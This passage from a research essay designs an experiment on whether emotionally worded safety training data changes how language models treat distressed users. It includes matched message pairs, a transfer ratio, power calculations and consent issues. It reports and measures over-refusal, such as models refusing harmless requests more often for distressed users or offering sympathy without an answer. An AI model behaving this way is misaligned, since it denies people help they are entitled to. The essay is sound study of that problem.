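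The paper presents the method as a way to handle emotionally charged situations, but its main results compare topics and methods rather than calm and distressed versions of the same message. A good score on self-harm therefore does not show how well the method works when a user is panicking.

Another approach, model spec midtraining, teaches a model the reasons behind its rules before it learns from example answers. In the matched pair of tenants, a model that has learned only to respond gently to distress may offer sympathy and leave out the notice period. It may be more likely to include the notice period if it has also learned why gentleness matters and why a person under strain still needs a usable answer. This is a reason to expect better transfer, but no benefit for distressed users has yet been shown. Success at applying a principle to new topics would be only indirect evidence of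 that benefit.

### Prompts, replies and the amount of training

None of these studies varies the emotion in the training prompts while keeping the quality of the replies and the number of examples the same, so they cannot show whether emotional data are valuable.

| Work | Emotion in training prompts | Replies | Comparison of calm and emotional messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PsychoSafe* | Not varied | 14 handwritten templates | No |
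| OpenAI's October update | Unpublished | New standard, with ideal answers from clinicians | None published |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Not varied | Warm or cold versions of the same replies | Yes, on factual questions |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Not varied | Adjusted while the model writes | No |

Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause, the style of the reply, so their result applies indirectly to emotional data. If a developer adds sad messages with warm answers and the model then makes more mistakes with sad users, the answers may be to blame even if the messages were useful. Conversely, clinicians' replies might improve a model's behaviour so much that a developer wrongly credits the emotional messages paired with them.

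Differences in the amount of training can also make results misleading. The fine-tuned *PsychoSafe* model was trained on 7,019 more examples than the original model, and training on any prompts paired with the same 14 replies might have produced most of its gains in refusal and referral. Klerings and colleagues avoided this problem in their Llama experiment on grammar by training two versions of the model on similar amounts of safety data with different wording. No one has yet published an equivalent comparison for emotional wording, so the improvements after distress training could be due as much to better answers as to distressed prompts.

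## What experiment with matched data would answer the question?

The missing experiment would train copies of one model on the same safety examples with the same replies, and vary only the emotional tone of the user messages. Klerings and colleagues did this with grammar, and their set-up would need few changes to test emotion. It also takes little compute. Each training run took about five hours on two graphics processors, because the team trained only a small set of added parameters (a method known as LoRA).

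### Writing the matched pairs

Every safety item needs a neutral version and an emotional one. The neutral version should give the same facts in about the same number of words, because simply adding an emotional sentence to a plain request would also make it longer and more personal. Two further versions help identify the cause of any difference.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Request alone | How do I end my lease early? |
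| Neutral | I separated from my partner last week and I'm sorting out the flat. How do I end my lease early? |
| Emotional | I separated from my partner last week and I'm in tears about the flat. How do I end my lease early? |
| Informal | Split w/ my partner last wk so yeah, sorting out the flat. How do I end my lease early? |

Comparing the neutral version with the request alone measures the effect of length and personal detail. Comparing the neutral version with the informal one measures the effect of a change in style without strong emotion. If the informal version causes as many needless refusals as the emotional one, the model is probably sensitive to unusual wording in general. The request is identical in all four versions, so its grammar cannot cause a difference.

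Language models can write such versions in bulk, but they tend to change more than instructed. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a model reverse the sentiment of answers from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. A reward model's scores did not return to their original values, so the rewriting must have changed something besides sentiment, such as spelling or formatting.

To cancel out the unwanted changes that rewriting introduces, Reber and colleagues compare two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. In this experiment, a model would make a neutral message emotional, then make the result neutral again. If it corrects spelling in both directions, both messages have corrected spelling and the effect cancels. This works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the outcome does not depend on the emotion.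 Reber and colleagues developed the method for answers, so using it on user messages would extend it.

Models may also refuse to reword some requests. When Klerings and colleagues had a model reword harmful training requests, they dropped any request it failed to reword in five attempts. If a model refuses emotional rewrites more often than neutral ones, the emotional training set could lose its most harmful requests. To keep the training sets matched, researchers should drop a failed request from all of them.

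Researchers should also decide what counts as a good pair before they see any results. Miao and colleagues did this for their calm and distressed openings. On five-point scales, the distressed versions had to score at least 1.5 points higher for distress on average, and the median naturalness score had to be at least 4 in both conditions. In the sample they checked, the two openings in every pair had to match in aim and in whether they were harmful.

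### Sorting the pairs by the right reply

Clinicians then judge whether both versions of an item need a reply with the same substance. Each clinician could see only one version and list what a good reply must contain, and the researchers would compare the lists. Gourabathina and colleagues used a similar method for medical triage. Asking clinicians how similar the two messages are would not settle whether the replies should have the same substance.

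The clinicians will not always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Agreement was poor, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement), and it was worst for suicide and self-harm. Raters differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged.

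When psychiatrists' ratings differ, averaging them could produce a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. Clinicians may agree more often on whether the reply's substance should change than on how good a reply is, because the question is narrower, but this is untested. The main analysis should use only the pairs on which they agree, with the disputed pairs reported separately. This leaves out some of the hardest cases, so the main results will probably overstate how well models behave in real use.

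The experiment also needs to vary emotion and danger separately. Jafari and colleagues wrote messages for every combination of three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness. A similar grid for danger and emotion could look like this, with every message ending in the same question about how far apart to space painkiller tablets.

| Tone | No sign of danger | Sign of danger |
|---|---|---|
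| Calm | The dentist told me to take painkillers this week. | I've stopped caring what happens to me. |
| Distressed | This toothache has me in tears. | I can't stop crying and I've stopped caring what happens to me. |

The substance of the right reply depends only on the column. The neutral training set would include calm disclosures of danger, so the model would learn how to respond to danger without seeing a distressed user. If it then responded badly to the distressed version, the emotional wording would be a plausible cause.

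### Four training sets

The researchers would train a base model in four ways and keep the other training data the same.

| Training set | Safety examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary examples take their place | Measures the starting point |
| Neutral | Every item in its neutral version | Measures how far calm examples carry over |
| Emotional | Every item in its emotional version | Shows whether safety carries over to calm users |
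| Mixed | Half the items in each version | Measures the benefit of including emotion |

All four sets need the same number of examples and tokens, because extra training can change a model's behaviour whatever the examples contain. The set without safety examples matters because a model may refuse some harmful requests even without safety training, as happened in the grammar experiment.

Both versions in a tone-only pair must also get the same reply. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an effect of kinder replies for an effect of the messages. Replies should still vary between items, since *PsychoSafe* reused 14 templates and its model's answers became less relevant. A separate comparison could add a kind opening sentence to the replies in half the training sets, to test whether warmth helps or harms.

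The mixed set has half as many neutral messages as the neutral set, which could make the model less safe with calm users, much as varied grammar made the Llama model less safe with commands. A second round with twice as many safety examples in each set would show whether any loss of safety comes from too few neutral messages.

Each training set also needs several runs with different random seeds, since two models trained on identical data can behave differently. Five runs for each of the four sets would take about 100 hours on the hardware that Klerings and colleagues used. Their model had 8 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment on a much larger model would take more compute but give better evidence about commercial systems.

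### Unfamiliar writers and emotions

Every model then answers both versions of new test items, including harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and everyday requests. Some test messages should express emotions that the training data leave out, such as anger, grief and shame if the training examples cover fear and sadness. A model that improves only on fear and sadness may have learned only to handle certain phrases. The grammar experiment did not include unfamiliar forms, so it could not check for this.

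Crisis messages should come from people who wrote none of the training examples. The judges would check whether each reply to them asks about safety, says where to get help and leaves the user room to continue. These specific criteria are a safer choice than an overall rating, because the clinicians who worked with Rein and colleagues barely agreed on overall ratings.

The judges should not know which training set a model had or which version of the message it received. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave their automated judge only the model's output. This keeps the prompt from swaying the judge, but it means the judge can't detect some errors, because a reply can look helpful without answering the question. The judge's final labels matched a human rater's on only 68.6% of 105 replies, and most disagreements were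 about replies that offered safe help in place of a full answer.

For tone-only pairs, the judge could see each reply beside the neutral version of the message, even when the model had received the emotional one. The judge could then check for the notice period without knowing that the tenant was in tears. A sympathetic opening would still reveal the tone, so someone else could remove such sentences first and score warmth separately. The judge needs the original text for messages that signal danger.

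### The transfer ratio

Let $S$ be a model's safety score on emotional test messages, with a subscript for its training set. The transfer ratio is

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{mixed}} - S_{\text{none}}}.$$

The ratio divides the improvement from neutral safety examples by the improvement from a set that includes emotional ones. The grammar results can illustrate the calculation if the safety score is 1 minus the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled at least once in ten attempts. Commands stand in for the neutral examples, and varied grammatical forms stand in for the mixed set.

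| Test form | None | Commands only | Varied forms | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Past question | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Statement | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.1 |

For conditionals, the improvement is 0.05 with commands and 0.82 with varied forms, so commands provided about 6% of the available benefit.

For emotion, a ratio near 1 would support the rival hypothesis, because calm examples would protect distressed users about as well as a mixture does. A ratio near 0 would mean the benefit comes almost entirely from the emotional examples, as the main hypothesis predicts. At 0.4, safety training would partly carry over, but adding emotional data would still help. If the mixture helped, a negative ratio would mean that training on calm examples made the model less safe with distressed users than no safety training.

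A ratio can be high even when both models perform badly. If the score is 0.40 without safety examples and 0.45 with either neutral or mixed safety examples, the ratio is 1, but most replies are still unsafe. The results should therefore include the scores as well as the ratio.

Small improvements also make the ratio unstable. In the statement row, each score comes from 100 requests, and the ratio exceeds 1 because the model trained on commands did better on just two of them. If mixed training brings almost no improvement, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless.

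The ratio also depends on the choice of score. If all the conditional requests had the same chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the failure rates per attempt would be about 21% without safety examples, 17% with commands and 1% with varied forms. The ratio would then be 0.17 instead of 0.06. Researchers should therefore choose the score before they see the results.

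The ratio works for harmful requests and crisis messages, where safety training should raise the score. It doesn't work for harmless requests, because a model without safety training may already answer nearly all of them. For those, the experiment should measure how much more often each model refuses the emotional version than the neutral one.

### A version for preference data

The same design can test reward models. Each item has a neutral and an emotional version of a prompt, with the same two answers for both. Clinicians confirm that the same answer is better in both cases. Researchers then train reward models on general preferences, either alone or with neutral, emotional or mixed safety pairs added, and measure how often each model ranks the better answer higher for each tone. They calculate the reward model's transfer ratio from these accuracies instead of the safety scores.

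The experiment should also record the margin between the two scores, because accuracy only measures whether the better answer scores higher. If the better answer leads by 1.5 points after a neutral prompt, the reward model predicts that raters would choose it 82% of the time. If the lead falls to 0.2 points after an emotional prompt, the predicted rate is 55%. The ranking is correct both times, but the smaller margin gives the language model a much weaker incentive to produce the better answer.

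A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the answers the same way in every tone-only pair and look perfectly robust. Pairs in which emotion signals danger can expose this fault. After an ordinary question about painkillers, an answer that gives the time between doses should rank above one that stops to ask about suicide. If the user also says they no longer care what happens to them, the order should reverse. A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly one of the two rankings right.

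Researchers could also use Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting answers twice to estimate how many points a reward model adds for sympathy alone, and whether that bonus grows when the prompt is emotional. A large bonus could explain why a language model learns to offer sympathy without an answer.

To find out which stage of training matters, researchers would vary the tone of the data in each stage separately.

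| SFT safety data | Preference safety data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Provides the baseline |
| Mixed | Neutral | Tests emotional data in SFT alone |
| Neutral | Mixed | Tests emotional data in the preference stage alone |
| Mixed | Mixed | Shows whether using both adds anything |

Later training stages did not consistently reduce the weakness for grammar. If the same is true for emotion, mixed preference data may not repair a model whose SFT data was all neutral. But if the preference stage alone can fix the problem, developers could improve an existing model without repeating its earlier training.

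The preference stage should first use DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. With reinforcement learning, each model writes its own answers during training, so the training data would start to differ in more than tone.

### How many pairs it takes

Comparing the two versions of each request is more precise than comparing overall averages, because some requests are harder than others whatever their tone. Only pairs in which the model handles one version well and the other badly provide evidence about which tone causes more failures.

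Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, explain how to analyse such data with McNemar's test. If $n_E$ pairs fail only in the emotional version and $n_N$ fail only in the neutral one, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_E - n_N)^2}{n_E + n_N},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The number of pairs required depends on the difference in failure rates, $\delta$, and the share of pairs that disagree, $p_d$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is approximately

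$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the two versions of a request get different results in 15% of pairs, and the true difference in failure rates is 5 percentage points, the experiment needs about 470 pairs. On average, the model would fail only on the emotional version in 47 of them and only on the neutral version in about 24. With failure rates of 15% and 10%, an unpaired test would need about 690 separate requests for each tone.

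Smaller effects need many more pairs. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 2,900. By the same formula, if 15% of the pairs disagreed, the 128 harmless pairs that Miao and colleagues tested would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 9.5 points or more. The 4.16-point increase they found for Llama was therefore too small to detect reliably.

The same calculation applies when two models answer the same emotional message, which is the comparison the transfer ratio is based on. Testing whether the gap between tones is larger in one model than in another would take roughly twice as many pairs if the two gaps vary independently.

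Düvel and Kopiez prefer an exact version of McNemar's test, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the usual exact version had considerably less power than a variant called mid-p. The mid-p test needed at most about three more pairs than the simple formula above gives, so it seems the better choice.

Six emotional versions of each of 470 requests would produce 2,820 pairs, but these pairs would not be independent, because a request that is easy in one version is probably easy in the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this kind of dependence by resampling whole questions, together with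 all their paraphrases.

Sampling several answers to each message reduces a different source of noise, the randomness in the model's own output. In an example by Miller with yes-or-no scoring, four answers per question halved the variance of the average, but no number of answers could reduce it by more than two-thirds. With several answers, each message's score would be the share of answers scored yes, so researchers would analyse the average difference within pairs instead of using McNemar's test. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to reduce this noise, since that also changes the model's behaviour.

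With four training sets, two tones and several emotions, some comparisons will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every pairwise comparison. If the main result were one of 12 comparisons and had to pass the strictest threshold, the experiment would need about 820 pairs instead of 470. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this increase. That comparison should be the neutral set against the mixed set on tone-only emotional messages.

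A non-significant result would not prove the rival hypothesis, because the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference. To support that hypothesis, researchers would have to show that any difference is too small to matter, by a limit they chose beforehand. With 470 pairs and a limit of 5 points, the measured difference would have to be within about 2 points of zero.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends two further checks. One compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. The other tests a change with a known effect. Changing the grammar of a request would be a good choice for this, since an experiment that misses the weakness on conditionals would probably also miss one on emotional messages.

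### A changed threshold or poorer judgement

A model that refuses distressed users more often may have become more cautious in general, or it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal rates alone do not separate these explanations, but signal detection theory can. Psychologists use it to study how well people tell a faint signal from noise.

Gupta and Tanwisuth apply it to refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

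$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

Miao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B are an example, if we count every harmful request that the model did not fulfil as refused. With a calm opening, $H$ was 98.44% and $F$ was 6.25%, so $d' = 3.69$ and $c = -0.31$. With a distressed opening, $H$ was 99.48% and $F$ was 22.91%, so $d' = 3.30$ and $c = -0.91$. The model became much readier to refuse and may also have become slightly worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

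The second conclusion is shaky, because Qwen fulfilled hardly any harmful requests. One more harmful answer to a distressed user would have lowered $d'$ by another 0.25. A model that refuses every harmful request causes a bigger problem, because $z(100\%)$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total, but $d'$ then depends heavily on the correction. The new experiment therefore needs harmful requests difficult enough that every model fails to refuse some.

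The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with different system prompts and found that the prompts mainly changed the threshold. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering, while changes in $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. A better system prompt might therefore raise the threshold again if distress only lowers it, but if distress reduces $d'$, the model probably needs better training data.

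The same analysis works for crisis messages. $H$ would be the share of dangerous messages after which the model asks about safety, and $F$ the share of distressed but safe messages after which it does so. If emotional training made a model ask everyone about suicide, the model would catch more real danger, but $c$ would fall while $d'$ stayed the same or dropped. A model that had learned to distinguish dangerous messages from distressed but safe ones would have a higher $d'$.

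This analysis treats every reply as a refusal or a non-refusal, so an empathetic deflection could count as an answer. To avoid this, judges should count any reply to a harmless request as a refusal unless it gives a real answer. The formulas also assume that the model's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. If that assumption is wrong, a change in threshold can look like a change in judgement.

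### Emotion carries information

One objection is that an emotional message and a calm one can never match perfectly, because expressed emotion is also information about the writer. Someone in tears about a flat may be less able to follow complicated advice, or more likely to be in danger, than someone who describes the same situation calmly, so a model could be right to answer them differently. Rewriting twice removes only accidental changes, and this information is part of the emotion itself.

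The main comparison gives the same emotional message to models with different training and judges every reply by the same standard, so it does not depend on perfectly matched test messages. Any information the emotion gives about the writer is available to every model, so it cannot explain why one does better than another.

Matching still matters in the training data, because the emotional set might teach the model more about users' circumstances as well as their tone. Keeping the facts the same in both versions limits this. Where the clinicians agree that the reply should not change, any remaining difference in information does not affect the right answer. If some of the benefit of emotional training comes from subtle information that can't be removed, developers would still get that benefit by adding emotional messages, but researchers could not attribute it to tone alone.

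### Consent and privacy

A second objection is that training on real crisis messages could violate the writers' privacy. Synthetic messages may not resemble what people write, but real ones contain some of the most private things a person can disclose, often including details about relatives or partners. People who post on a support forum have not agreed to help train a chatbot. A language model can also repeat parts of its training text word for word, including private data, so removing names would not fully protect the writers.

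Researchers can reduce the risk by using real messages only for testing. They could pay clinicians, actors and people who have been through a crisis to write the training examples, after explaining clearly how the examples will be used. They would keep the real messages on a secure system and publish the scores without the text. They would not need a neutral version of each real message, because two models' answers to the same message already form a pair.

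*Beyond Simulations* shows that researchers can study real conversations with consent. Its team analysed de-identified transcripts from users who had opted in, and a medical school's review board approved the study. But users of Ash, the mental health app in the study, may differ from people who use a general chatbot, and consent to a safety analysis would not cover training a model. Nobody should be asked for consent during a crisis, so researchers should ask afterwards and let people withdraw their messages before testing begins.

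The same study gives some reason to include real messages. The app's failure rates on published suicide and self-harm tests ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. In 20,000 real conversations, reviewers found three mentions of self-harm risk where the app offered no crisis resources, and no such cases involving suicide risk. This is only weak evidence that synthetic messages are harder, because the published tests ran without the app's separate safety classifier and measured different failures. The new experiment could give the same models real and synthetic messages and apply the same criteria to both. If the models rank in the same order on both, later studies could rely more on synthetic messages.
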